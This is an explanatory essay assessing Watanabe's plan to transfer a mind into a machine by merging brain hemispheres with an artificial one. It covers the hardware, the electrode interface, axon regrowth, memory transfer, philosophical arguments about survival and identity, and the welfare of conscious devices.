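The largest detailed simulation of a mammal's cortex so far ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, in 2025. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulation was far more detailed than the model above because each neuron had hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds.

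Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told the news site GeekWire that the simulation leaves out plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond, and has no detailed sensory input. The team built it from databases of cell types and the pathways between regions, without a synapse-by-synapse map. Arkhipov said that running such a model shows that it is technically feasible but does not make it "complete or accurate".

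An artificial hemisphere would have to run in real time to exchange signals with a living one. With simpler neurons, this looks achievable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons cost the same, half a human cortex would need

- 3 to 42 quadrillion operations per second, when Fugaku can do more than 400 quadrillion
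- 160 to 315 terabytes of memory, which is about what 550 to 1,100 of the largest current AI chips hold.

Moving signals between the chips quickly enough is harder, and a useful model might need more detail than this. Even so, the computer is the part of Watanabe's plan closest to being ready.

Training would take more computing than running the finished network. Eighty years of waking life is about 53 years of continuous video, which would take 1,700 years to play once at the speed of the Fugaku simulation. Using simpler neurons would shorten this, and so would training many copies at once on different footage and combining what they learn, as AI companies do now.

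### Neutral consciousness as a technical target

Watanabe describes the neutral consciousness he expects in the trained network as "one-size-fits-all", so engineers could build one design for everybody.

Making the device neutral may be difficult. Its wiring has to come from somebody's brain, and many people who want to preserve brains for uploading believe that a person's memories survive in that wiring. If they are right, the device might start with traces of the donor's memories, unless training erased them or engineers combined the wiring of several donors. Training could also add new memories. The network could learn what faces look like from a lifetime of video without remembering particular faces, but a humanlike brain would probably remember some.

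Showing that the device is conscious would be harder still. Watanabe told Research Features that once the network's activity is very much like a mammalian brain's, consciousness has "likely" emerged. Engineers would therefore need to know in detail what human brain activity looks like. Nobody has recorded every pulse from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and recordings of single neurons in people come from tiny areas during medical treatment. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted questions about its usefulness and feasibility. Such data might give Watanabe's engineers a better target, but probably not one detailed to the level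 of single neurons.

Engineers could already run coarser checks, such as testing whether the device's activity has the spectrum of waking cortex or the slow waves of deep sleep. This would help them find faults, but a network trained to produce realistic activity could pass without having any experience.

The subjective test would also be incomplete, because it could not show what, if anything, the device experiences on its own. The test applies only while the device is connected to a living brain, so a device that passed might have been conscious all along or might have become conscious only when signals from the living hemisphere reached it.

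### An interface between the hemispheres

Surgeons would slide the electrode sheet between the cut ends of the commissures. The sheet is a CMOS chip, made with the same technology as computer processors and camera sensors. Once the axons had grown onto the chip's tissue coating, each would ideally have its own electrode, through which the machine could read the axon's pulses or send it new ones. Watanabe told Tada that this would fully reproduce the quality and quantity of the fibres that join the hemispheres.

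Reading signals from the left hemisphere should be easier than writing signals into it. When an axon is cut, the part still attached to its cell body can survive, but the part beyond the cut dies. The living axon ends on the left side of the gap therefore all belong to neurons in the left hemisphere, and they normally carry signals out of it. The fibres that used to bring signals in from the right hemisphere die because they have been cut off from their cell bodies.

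The sheet could still send pulses backwards along the outgoing axons, since axons can conduct in both directions. These pulses would reach the neurons that used to send signals across the gap, not the ones that used to receive them. The two groups are often close together and connected, so this might be good enough, but it would not reproduce the original signals. Another option is to put young neurons in the coating and have them grow new axons into the hemisphere, where they would have to find suitable partners among billions of neurons.

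### Why Watanabe avoids the grey matter

Watanabe's objection to electrodes in the grey matter is based on *Direct Activation of Sparse, Distributed Populations of Cortical Neurons by Electrical Microstimulation*, a 2009 paper in *Neuron* by Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid. They passed small currents through an electrode in the visual cortex of animals and used a microscope to see which neurons became active.

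Histed and his colleagues found that a small current activated a sparse scattering of neurons, some of them far from the electrode's tip, rather than the ball of neurons around the tip that many researchers had expected. When they moved the tip by about 30 micrometres, less than the width of many human hairs, a different set of neurons responded. The pattern remained when they blocked the synapses that pass excitation between neurons, so the current was activating the cells directly. It probably excited axons passing close to the tip, and the cell bodies of those axons could be almost anywhere nearby. An engineer therefore cannot activate one particular group of neurons simply by putting an electrode next to them.

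In a later study, *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (2023), Yun, Mishler and colleagues sent single pulses through one electrode at a time in the motor cortex of three awake macaques. The pulses triggered activity in neurons across the whole electrode array, typically followed by up to 150 milliseconds of inhibition. These effects would also make it hard for a spiking network to deliver precisely timed signals.

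These findings are a strong argument against using such electrodes to merge two hemispheres, but they don't support Watanabe's broader claim that his interface is probably the only plausible way for a brain to communicate sufficiently with a machine. Stimulating the cortex has already given people useful sensations. *Advanced neuroprosthetic electrode design optimized by electromagnetic finite element simulation* cites a 2016 human study that used stimulation to restore touch, and a 2021 system in which touch signals helped a person control a robotic arm. Light is another possibility, because researchers can genetically modify neurons so that light activates them. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* cites experiments in which activating dozens to hundreds of cortical neurons this way was enough for detection. Using this method in people would require altering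 a great many neurons, but light can target chosen cells more selectively than an electric current can.

The 2009 result is also a problem for Watanabe's own interface. If current excites any axons near the electrode, it is hard to stimulate just one in a bundle made almost entirely of axons. The corpus callosum has about 200 million axons in a cross-section of roughly 650 square millimetres, or about 0.3 per square micrometre. A current that reached 15 micrometres in every direction along the surface would excite about 200 of them. Watanabe's design depends on axons attaching so firmly to their electrodes that a much weaker current is enough.

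### The number of channels

Engineers would need to space the electrodes less than two micrometres apart to give every callosal axon its own. Camera chips already have 200 million light sensors smaller than this, so Watanabe's choice of CMOS is sensible. Unlike light sensors, though, the electrodes would have to stay in contact with living cells and send them current.

One of the most advanced brain implants made this way is BISC, a flexible chip 50 micrometres thick that rests on the brain's surface. According to Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips on the Brain*, current medical implants use separate components in a bulky canister, while BISC puts everything on one chip that takes up less than a thousandth of the space. *A wireless subdural-contained brain-computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) reports that BISC can record from only a fraction of its electrodes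 at once. An earlier paper, *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings* (2024), reports that it has 16,384 channels for stimulation.

| | Number on BISC | Callosal axons for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 65,536 | About 3,000 |
| Stimulation channels | 16,384 | About 12,000 |
| Simultaneous recording channels | 1,024 | About 200,000 |

Neuralink's first human implants, which go into the cortex, also had 1,024 electrodes. The true gap is wider than these ratios, because an electrode on the brain's surface picks up the combined activity of many neurons, and Watanabe wants to distinguish individual axons.

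The split-brain patient BT's hemispheres worked together with only about 10% of his corpus callosum intact, which gives some reason to think an interface need not reach every fibre. A tenth of the fibres would be about 20 million, or roughly 20,000 for each of BISC's recording channels. But BT's surviving fibres had never lost their natural connections, and his brain had had years to adapt. An interface that reached 20 million axons through imperfect contacts might do much worse.

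Cochlear implants are a more hopeful comparison. They stimulate the auditory nerve, which has about 30,000 fibres, with about two dozen electrodes at most, yet many users can understand speech, which shows that a brain can learn to use a very crude signal. *Behavioral and Electrophysiological Effects of Cortical Microstimulation Parameters* calls them perhaps the greatest success in producing perceptions by electrical stimulation. However, a cochlear implant only has to supply the brain with data, whereas Watanabe's interface is supposed to merge two streams of experience, and nobody knows how many channels that would take.

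Heat may limit the number of channels before manufacturing does. If each channel used only a millionth of a watt, 200 million of them would use 200 watts, about ten times as much as the entire brain. Even 20 million would use about as much power as the brain does, and they would release it as heat in a thin sheet surrounded by delicate tissue.

### Whether the axons would regrow

In adult mammals, cut axons in the brain and spinal cord normally do not regrow far, unlike those in the nerves of an arm or leg. The neurons have lost much of their ability to grow, and both the scar tissue at the injury and the fatty insulation around other axons contain molecules that inhibit growth. Researchers have made a minority of cut axons regrow in mice by removing genes that restrain growth, but doing this to healthy human neurons would be risky.

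Watanabe's plan has two advantages over attempts to repair a spinal cord. The axons would only have to grow the short distance to the sheet, and the coating could support their growth better than scar tissue does. In 1981, Samuel David and Albert Aguayo found that neurons in the brainstem and spinal cord of adult rats could grow axons for centimetres through a graft of nerve from outside the central nervous system. This suggests that their surroundings are a large part of why damaged axons fail to regrow, although neurons in the cortex may respond less well to better surroundings.

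Yoshiho Ikeuchi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo has joined two brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, by guiding their axons towards each other inside a device. *Understanding the mechanisms of the human brain by building and connecting tissues*, from the university's Institute of Industrial Science, reports that the result partly resembles two hemispheres joined by the corpus callosum. But the organoids' neurons are young and grow readily, so this does not show that adult axons would do the same.

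The axons would not need to reach particular electrodes, because engineers could work out afterwards which axon had reached which electrode. For example, they could flash pictures in the half of the visual field that the living hemisphere processes and record which electrodes responded. To learn what a pulse from each electrode does, they would have to send one and observe the effect. Testing 200 million electrodes at ten per second would take more than seven months, though testing distant electrodes at the same time would shorten this. They would also have to match each axon to a suitable place in the artificial hemisphere, whose generic wiring would differ from the wiring the person had lost.

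If too few axons attached, the volunteer would be left with a permanently split brain. Surgeons accept that outcome in some people with severe epilepsy, but a healthy volunteer would gain nothing from the cut.

### Is a decade realistic?

In 2022, Watanabe estimated that the hardware would take about a decade. In his interview with Tada, published the same year, he hoped to have the interface within 20 years. The two are just about compatible if the first is the best case and the second is what he expects, but they imply quite different dates, around 2032 and 2042.

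Past progress in recording gives a rough idea of how ambitious both dates are. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, which means it has doubled roughly every two and a half years. Going from 1,024 channels to 200 million takes between 17 and 18 doublings.

| Target | Doubling time needed from the end of 2026 |
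|---|---|
| 200 million channels by 2032 | About 4 months |
| 20 million channels by 2032 | About 5 months |
| 200 million channels by 2042 | About 11 months |
| 20 million channels by 2042 | About 13 months |

If channel counts keep growing at the past rate, reaching 200 million will take about 45 years. With funding, chip designers could go much faster, since existing factories can make chips with enough elements. Nobody knows how to speed up the biological part to the same extent. Surgeons would have to implant the sheet in animals, wait months for axons to grow, check that the connections last, and repeat this for each new version.

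Developers of clinical implants are pursuing other goals. JiMED, a company founded in Osaka in 2020, is developing a wireless implant that would let people who are fully paralysed communicate and control external devices. NEDO, a Japanese state agency that funds new technology, has given the project a grant of 265 million yen. NEDO's *Development and commercialization of a wireless implantable BMI* (2025) records the grant and a plan for a trial in patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Osaka University, where the technology began, describes the trial as upcoming. The implant uses a sheet of electrodes to read brain activity. Its patients do not need it to write signals into the brain or reach single axons, so most of Watanabe's interface would still have to be invented even if the implant succeeded completely.

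A computer that can run a simplified hemisphere in real time therefore seems plausible within a decade, but the human interface seems very unlikely by then. The mapped and trained network, which Watanabe does not count as hardware, may also take longer than the computer, since researchers do not expect even a mouse connectome until the late 2030s. AI could bring that date forward by tracing neurons faster, and it might help train the network.

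The riskiest assumption, that adult axons will attach to an implanted chip and keep carrying signals, is one of the cheapest to test. Researchers could cut part of a rodent's corpus callosum, insert a small coated chip with a few hundred electrodes, and check whether axons attach to it and still carry signals a year later. They would not need a connectome or an artificial hemisphere. If no coating worked, Watanabe would have to find another way to connect the device to the brain.

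## Moving memories and the question of who survives

Even if the axons attach to the chip and the person passes the subjective test, seeing the whole scene with one living hemisphere and one artificial one, the artificial hemisphere would have none of the person's memories. If the living hemisphere died then, the remaining consciousness would not even know the person's name. Watanabe therefore wants to move the person's memories into the machine while the living brain still works.

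He models the rest of the procedure on callosotomy, but callosotomy doesn't show how to do this step. When a surgeon separates two living hemispheres, each keeps memories from the years they were connected, whereas an artificial hemisphere would have to acquire them.

### Copying a memory by recalling it

Watanabe proposes to transfer memories through joint recall. Whenever the person remembers something, either naturally or because a small electric current triggers the memory, the artificial hemisphere is supposed to retrieve the same memory. Research Features attributes this simultaneous retrieval to the consciousness the two halves share. The device then has to store the memory by turning brief activity into lasting changes in its own connections, a process called consolidation.

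According to KAKEN, the aim is for the living and artificial halves to relate to each other as the left and right halves of a living brain do.

"Retrieve" is a slightly misleading word, because the device has nothing stored yet. It would have to build the memory from the signals it receives. Simulated networks can do something like this with a simple learning rule. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of two units and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, then

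new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + η × xᵢ × xⱼ

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Units that are active together become more strongly connected, so activating some of them later tends to bring back the rest. The rule stores whatever pattern occurs, including any errors.

Errors are likely because the device can learn about the person's memory only from the signals that cross the interface. Suppose the person remembers their grandmother's kitchen, and the signals convey a kitchen, an old woman and the smell of soup. The device's generative model could fill in the rest from kitchens in its training video. The result might be vivid but mostly wrong, and after the living half of the brain died, nobody could compare it with the original.

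Research Features cites no experiment in which one network acquired a memory this way. The nearest evidence comes from a 1961 paper in *Science*, in which Steele Russell and Sidney Ochs reported training rats to press a lever for food while a chemical silenced one side of the cortex. When they silenced the trained side instead, the rats behaved as if they had never learned the task. But if the rats first made a single rewarded press with both sides working, they could later do the task using the untrained side.

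This is encouraging, though the psychologist Allen Schneider later argued that silencing half the cortex changes how the whole situation seems to a rat, which could produce the same results without any memory moving between hemispheres. The rats also had their natural connections and actually pressed the lever, whereas Watanabe needs one hemisphere to learn far more complicated memories from the other's recollection, through an artificial link.

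Triggering memories with electric currents has some basis in surgery. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, stimulated the brains of awake epilepsy patients to find the tissue responsible for their seizures. In 1963, he and Phanor Perot reported that 40 of 520 patients whose temporal lobes they had stimulated had experiences such as hearing a familiar song or seeing a scene from their past. Penfield could not choose which memory would appear, and some of the experiences were more like dreams. Penfield's electrodes stimulated the cortex, whereas Watanabe wants to keep his at the commissures. Watanabe does not say whether stimulation there would be enough to trigger recall or whether the person would need further implants.

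The transfer would also take time. If the person recalled one memory every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, and each memory needed five repetitions, they could transfer about 1,150 memories a day, or a million in about 2.4 years. Nobody knows how many memories a person has or how many repetitions the device would need. A healthy volunteer could probably tolerate this schedule, but someone with a terminal illness might not live long enough to finish.

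### What recall would leave behind

People never consciously recall some of what they learn. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. Skills like this depend heavily on the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, and the cerebellum, which is outside the hemispheres. Recalling an afternoon of cycling would not teach the device to ride a bicycle. It might pick up some skills by taking part while the person practised them, but the person would have to think of practising everything they wanted to keep, including their handwriting and accent.

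People also recognise much more than they can recall. In 1973, the psychologist Lionel Standing showed volunteers up to 10,000 pictures and found that they could later distinguish most of them from new ones. They could not have listed more than a small fraction unprompted. Old photographs and conversations with friends would help Watanabe's volunteer, but any memory that nothing prompted would be lost.

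Temperament is even harder to transfer. A person's sense of humour or fear of dogs may come from events they forgot long ago. The device might gradually learn these traits from the living hemisphere's reactions, but it would be learning to imitate those reactions and could easily respond wrongly in unusual situations.

In the two-pair version of the plan, the artificial left hemisphere would have to learn from the living right one, which usually cannot speak. The artificial hemisphere might already have language from its training, but it would have little chance to learn how this person talks. Engineers could join the two artificial halves early so they could share what each had learned, but that would change the order of Watanabe's procedure, and the order affects how many minds there are.

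### The argument for seamlessness

Watanabe calls the procedure seamless because he thinks that the person does not die at any point in it. His argument seems to be:

1. People survive a callosotomy.
2. Each separated hemisphere continues the original stream of consciousness.
3. When a living hemisphere merges with an artificial one, the stream extends into the artificial one.
4. Losing one hemisphere of a merged pair is not death.
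5. The person therefore continues in the machine after both living hemispheres have died.

Premise 1 is true in the everyday sense, but it is compatible with Pinto's view that each patient remains a single conscious subject after the operation. If he is right, the patients survive because the operation did not divide their consciousness, and premise 2 is false.

Premise 2 also depends on whether "continues" means that experience goes on without a gap or that the same subject goes on having it. On Christof Koch's reading of integrated information theory, the first could happen without the second, because one mind gives way to two when the surgeon cuts enough fibres, and there need be no gap in experience when it happens. An unbroken stream of experience doesn't seem necessary for survival either. General anaesthesia often stops experience for hours, and hardly anyone thinks that it kills the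 patient. Watanabe could say that the patient survives because the same brain wakes up, but then survival would depend on keeping the same brain, and the machine is not the same brain.

Premise 3 assumes that the subjective test works. Even if it does, it is not obvious why we should call the survivor the person and not the device. Watanabe expects the device to have a neutral consciousness of its own before anyone connects it. Merging would then combine two streams, and after the living half died, the remaining stream would be equally continuous with the person's and the device's. By Watanabe's reasoning, the device would have survived too, with a new set of memories.

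The two streams might combine to varying degrees. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu discuss interfaces that would let people share thoughts, emotions and sensory experiences directly, and place joined minds on a spectrum from loosely linked pairs to a full merger. A person who shared only a visual field with the device would be towards the loose end. The person's half of the partnership could die while the device's half went on, much as one close friend can outlive another.

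Premise 4 has good support from medicine. When surgeons remove a hemisphere to treat epilepsy, doctors and families say that the patient survived. Wiley and Koene point out in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy* (2016) that nobody describes this as partial survival. But the remaining half is the patient's own, with memories it already had, whereas in Watanabe's procedure it would be a machine with whatever memories it had acquired.

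Suppose the living half dies one minute after the connection is made, before any memories have crossed. Premises 3 and 4 imply that the person has survived as a machine with none of their memories or character. Few people would want that. If Watanabe agrees that such survival would not be worth having, then an unbroken stream of consciousness is not enough without memory. But a brain scan could also preserve memories, perhaps more of them, so he still needs to explain what the stream adds.

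Partial transfer raises the same problem less starkly, because it is unclear whether a person survives if 60% of their memories are transferred. One answer is that survival comes in degrees. A July 2026 talk at a philosophy conference, AAP (2026), examined three ways to fit this idea into the view that a person is a series of stages over time. One of them lets the connection between stages vary in strength. That would suit Watanabe's procedure, although patients usually hope for more than partial survival.

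### How many minds there would be

Dominic Wilkinson, a neonatologist and professor of ethics at Oxford, wrote about "brain twinning" on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog in May 2024. He imagines a patient, C, who has an untreatable illness and goes through Watanabe's procedure, and he counts the subjects at each stage. The table compares his count with the order of events in Research Features.

| Stage | Wilkinson's order | Watanabe's order |
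|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 1: C | 1: C |
| After the cut | 2: the left and right living halves | 2: the same |
| After connection to the device | 2: each living half merged with an artificial half | 2: the same |
| Next step | 3: each living half, and the joined artificial halves | 2: each artificial half, after the living halves have died |
| End | 1: the joined artificial halves | 1: the same |

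If surgeons also rejoined the two living halves, Wilkinson's three minds would become two, one biological and one artificial. His count of three depends on somebody disconnecting the artificial halves from the living ones before joining the artificial halves to each other. If all the links stayed open, the four hemispheres would form a chain and might share a single consciousness.

Both counts depend on a split brain having two subjects. On Pinto's view, there would be only one subject after the cut, and it is unclear what would happen to that subject when each half was connected to an artificial hemisphere.

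Wilkinson then asks which of the two minds after the cut, A or B, is C. Numerical identity is the relation that a thing has only to itself, however closely other things resemble it. If C were numerically identical to both A and B, then A and B would be the same mind. But A could die while B lived on, so C cannot be both. There is also no good reason to pick one over the other, since both have the same claim to be C. Wilkinson compares this to the roughly 1 in 200 early embryos that split into identical twins. Neither twin is the original embryo, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo died.

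The merger causes a second problem of this kind for numerical identity, even in the single-pair version of the procedure. If the person and the neutral device are both identical to the mind that remains at the end, then the person was identical to the device all along, even when it was running in a laboratory before the two were connected.

Watanabe's order has one advantage here, because the two streams later rejoin. Derek Parfit's 1984 philosophy book *Reasons and Persons* describes an imaginary student who can separate his hemispheres at will. With little time left in a physics exam, he lets each half try a different calculation for ten minutes, then reunites them to write up the better answer. Most people would say that a single student sat the exam, with a divided mind for part of it. Someone could say the same about Watanabe's volunteer, but the student keeps the same brain and body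 throughout.

### Parfit's divided person

In Parfit's best-known case of division, a man's body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two identical brothers. Surgeons move one half of his brain into each brother's body, and the halves are never reunited. Both people who wake up remember his life, have his character and believe they are him.

If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say the man had survived, since people can live with one hemisphere. When both halves survive, his relationship to each survivor is just as good as it would have been to a single one. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that the man has lost nothing worth caring about, even though he is not identical to either survivor. Philosophers call such a division fission.

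Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is "Relation R", meaning psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. *What Matters in Survival* explains that this relation, unlike identity, can branch. On this view, Watanabe's volunteer need not worry about which successor is really them if enough of their psychology reaches the machine.

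Some philosophers think that each of us is a human organism. If so, the man in Parfit's case dies with his body, and so does Watanabe's volunteer, however well the machine works. Jeff McMahan thinks that we are minds, and that a mind survives only if enough of its original brain does. On his view, there would be a case that the man's mind survives in each brother, but nobody would survive the death of the last living hemisphere in Watanabe's procedure. A defender of Watanabe could suggest that a device becomes part of the brain after working with it for years, but McMahan intends his view to exclude replicas of brain tissue.

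The philosopher Huaping Wang reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in a particular physical system and cannot move to another one. On this view, if the upload is not conscious, its continuation is worthless, and if it is conscious, its consciousness is its own and not the original person's. Watanabe's merging stage seems to answer this, since he wants one consciousness to span both systems before either stops. But Wang could reply that each half always had its own experience and that the person's own ended with the living tissue.

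Someone who wants to hold that the *person* survives, and not just what matters, could say that identity branches. Wiley and Koene take this view and refer readers to a 2015 paper by Michael Cerullo for a fuller account. On this view, a mind can split into several descendants, each with an equal claim to continue the original. "Continue" here means something like descent in a family tree, where two sisters have the same mother without being the same person. It cannot mean numerical identity, because the descendants are not identical to each other. To handle Watanabe's merger, the tree would need to allow branches to join.

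An advantage of the branching view is that it does not automatically favour biological tissue. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) disputes the common assumption that if an upload and the original body both exist, the original stream stays with the body and the upload starts a new one. The question would be urgent at Wilkinson's three-mind stage, when two living hemispheres and an artificial mind could all claim to be C.

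One can also accept Parfit's view of identity without accepting his view of fission. Savage (2019), in *What Matters in Survival* (not the notes on Parfit with the same main title), argues that fission may not preserve what matters, because what matters depends partly on things outside a person's psychology. Two people who share a past but must now compete for one job and one marriage have arguably each lost something. This worry applies less to Watanabe's volunteer, whose two streams would share a body and then a machine.

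Parfit's view is probably the most helpful one for Watanabe, but if it is right, Watanabe's main objection to the older method fails. Parfit thought that any cause of psychological continuity could be good enough, including a machine that scans a body, destroys it and builds a replica elsewhere. On this view, a scanned copy of a dead person's brain could also preserve everything that matters.

### Whether a gradual transfer is better than a scan

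Wiley and Koene argue against the preference for gradual methods. They reject the claim that a person survives if devices slowly replace their neurons in place, but dies if technicians scan the brain and build a copy, even if both methods produce the same object, down to the last atom. Both advocate uploading (Koene founded the organisation Carboncopies, and Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation), but their argument does not depend on uploading being feasible.

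They compare both methods with a third, in which artificial neurons replace all the living ones at the same instant.

1. Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement mainly in distance. The copy might be a few metres from the original brain, whereas each artificial neuron would be tens of microns from the cell it replaces. It would be strange if a person survived a move of 50 microns but not one of 5 metres, or survived a bit less with every added centimetre.
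2. Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing every neuron in 100 days would take about 10,000 replacements a second, and doing it in one day would take a million. It would be just as strange if some particular rate marked the line between life and death.
3. Scan-and-copy and gradual replacement therefore have the same status. Either the person survives both or the person survives neither.

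They prefer the first option. One might object that vague boundaries are common. A heap of sand eventually stops being a heap if you remove grains one at a time, although no single grain makes the difference. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone already agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas it is in dispute whether the two kinds of upload differ.

Their appeal to identical products is less convincing. A forged banknote might match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery because of where it came from. Identity over time depends on history, so it would not be surprising if two identical objects with different histories contained different people's minds. Wiley and Koene could answer that history matters for banknotes because of a law, and that nobody has found anything comparable for persons. That answer puts the burden of proof on people who believe in streams of consciousness,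 but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The argument does not apply directly to Watanabe's route, because his device, unlike a scanned copy, would have generic wiring and only the memories transferred to it. But the argument is easy to adapt. Suppose that two procedures produce the same final machine, one after two years of shared consciousness and the other by copying alone, and that we then shorten the shared period to a day, a second and a thousandth of a second. Watanabe can say that any real period of shared experience differs in kind from none. But a thousandth of a second is probably too short for an experience, so he would need to set a minimum and explain why a machine whose shared period fell just short of it would contain somebody else.

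He could accept a vague minimum and still argue that the two ends of the scale differ, because in the merged experience the person was conscious in both places at once, which never happens with a scan. Wiley and Koene's argument does not show that this difference is irrelevant. But the difference matters only to someone who already thinks that survival depends on the stream of consciousness, and the example of anaesthesia gives some reason to doubt that.

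Watanabe's route would let the person spend months with the device, check whether it remembered things correctly, and back out if it did not, a practical advantage that Wiley and Koene deliberately set aside. Doctors could also rehearse the final stage by briefly anaesthetising the living hemisphere and asking the person afterwards what the interval was like. As with the subjective test, a good report would not prove that anyone had experienced the interval, but it would be more of a check than someone gets before a post-mortem scan. A sufficiently good scan, however, might capture skills and half-forgotten memories that joint recall would miss.

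### Sasaki's criterion of survival

Shunsuke Sasaki, a master's student in Watanabe's laboratory, is studying what might count as the right kind of cause in Relation R. The University of Tokyo lists several of his presentations in 2026 and a talk he gave to the ethics project in his first year on redefining identity, survival and death in causal terms. The fullest public account of this work is *Fission and the Fear of Death* (2026), an extended abstract for a poster at a conference in Utrecht. The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026) gives the conference dates as 30 June to 3 July.

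Sasaki uses the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. The basic idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it, is roughly that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. From this Sasaki builds up a definition of survival:

- A state X at one time is causally connected to a later state Y if Y depends on X in a way that holds up when someone intervenes on X, for example by rewriting a memory.
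- Causal continuity consists of chains of such connections running forward in time.
- A causally continuous entity is a future being whose causal continuity with a present one is about as strong as in normal biological survival.
- A person survives at a later time if and only if at least one such entity exists then.

The words "at least one" let the definition cover fission without contradiction, since a person with two successors survives. Sasaki applies the definition to a teletransporter that scans someone on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original dying instead of destroying them at once. The person who stepped into the scanner survives on Mars, because altering their memories before the scan would have altered the replica's. The dying person does not survive, since altering their memories after the scan changes nothing on Mars. Parfit thought that having a replica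 made such a death about as good as ordinary survival, but Sasaki thinks the dying person is right to be afraid.

He distinguishes the fear of how one's absence will affect others, the fear of the process of dying, and an "existential" fear that one's subjective self will end permanently. A replica can relieve the first by looking after the person's family, but it cannot relieve the third once it has branched from that person. He makes the same point about a remote replica and a dying "local branch" in his abstract for a talk on 24 August, in the programme of the European Society for Analytic Philosophy's *ECAP12* (2026).

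Sasaki also argues that a person can survive a procedure and still have good reason to avoid it. The dying person on Earth is a continuation of the one who entered the scanner, who should therefore care about that suffering in advance. A "clean" branching, which destroys the original at the moment the replica appears, is better than a "messy" one that leaves someone behind to contemplate their death.

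This applies fairly directly to Watanabe's procedure, though the abstract does not discuss it. While the link is open, changes in the living hemisphere can still reach the artificial one. If engineers disconnected the artificial halves early and joined them together, as in Wilkinson's count of three, the living halves would become dead ends, each conscious until it died. Keeping the link open until the living tissue fails would avoid most of this. Even then, a thought in the last few minutes might not reach the device in time to be stored.

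The criterion is not detailed enough to settle whether the volunteer survives. Rewriting a memory that had never crossed to the device would make no difference to the device, and Sasaki does not say how many memories can be missing in this way while continuity remains "comparable" to normal survival. Woodward also notes that critics call interventionism circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. This is a bigger problem for a theory of what causation is than for Sasaki, who could take causation for granted and ask only which causal relations matter for survival.

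More surprisingly, the criterion gives Watanabe little reason to prefer his own method. Sasaki counts the person who enters the teletransporter as surviving, and a teletransporter works by scanning and copying. By the same reasoning, a person could survive through a sufficiently accurate scan made after death, since altering their memories while they were alive would have altered the upload's. That branching would also be clean, because the original person would no longer be alive to fear anything.

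Watanabe could object that Sasaki's definition leaves out consciousness. An unconscious machine that stored a person's memories and responded as that person would have could depend on the person's earlier states in all the ways Sasaki requires. But Sasaki wants to explain the fear that subjective experience will end, and such a machine would have none. If he required the successor to be conscious, deciding whether a volunteer had survived would again depend on a reliable test of machine consciousness.

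## The welfare of artificial hemispheres and uploaded minds

Watanabe's plan could affect the welfare of the machine as well as the volunteer, because he expects the machine to be conscious before anyone connects it to a person. The machine might then be a welfare subject, meaning a being for whom things can go well or badly. A car is not a welfare subject, since a scratch may be bad for its owner but isn't bad for the car.

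Watanabe's public remarks on safety are mostly about protecting people. He told Tada that the slightest mistake during an upload could let an "evil consciousness" into the machine, and that conscious machines should follow the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. These laws say that a robot may not harm humans, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two duties. Such rules would be bad for uploaded people, who would have to obey almost any order.

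Ota's outline of the state-funded ethics project does not mention the welfare of the device. But Tsutomu Sawai, who leads another of the project's groups, has worked on a closely related problem concerning brain organoids.

### Whether neutral consciousness is enough

A "neutral" consciousness would lack any particular person's memories, but it might still have feelings, just as a newborn baby can feel pain without having a life story.

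Niikawa, Sakaguchi and Sawai (2021), in *ヒト脳オルガノイドの意識をめぐる哲学・倫理学的考察* ("Philosophical and ethical considerations on the consciousness of human brain organoids"), discuss what else a conscious being needs to have welfare. They focus on valenced experience, which is good or bad in itself for the one who has it. Examples include pain, pleasure, a vague lethargy and the thought that one's family dislikes one. They treat the capacity for such experience as sufficient for moral status, which means that others should take a being's interests into account. They think a more primitive consciousness, without valence, might not be enough. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, describes a similar position, that moral status is closely tied to the capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering.

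Chalmers disagrees. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, he imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain, and argues that killing one for convenience would still be wrong. This suggests that preferences can matter morally without pleasure or pain. It is less clear that consciousness alone matters, since nothing would matter to a device that saw colours but neither liked, disliked nor wanted anything.

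Watanabe's device is unlikely to be that simple. A human hemisphere includes the insula, the cingulate cortex and the amygdala, which all contribute to pain or fear. If engineers copy the wiring of a whole hemisphere and the result is conscious, they should expect it to be able to feel bad.

### The device in training

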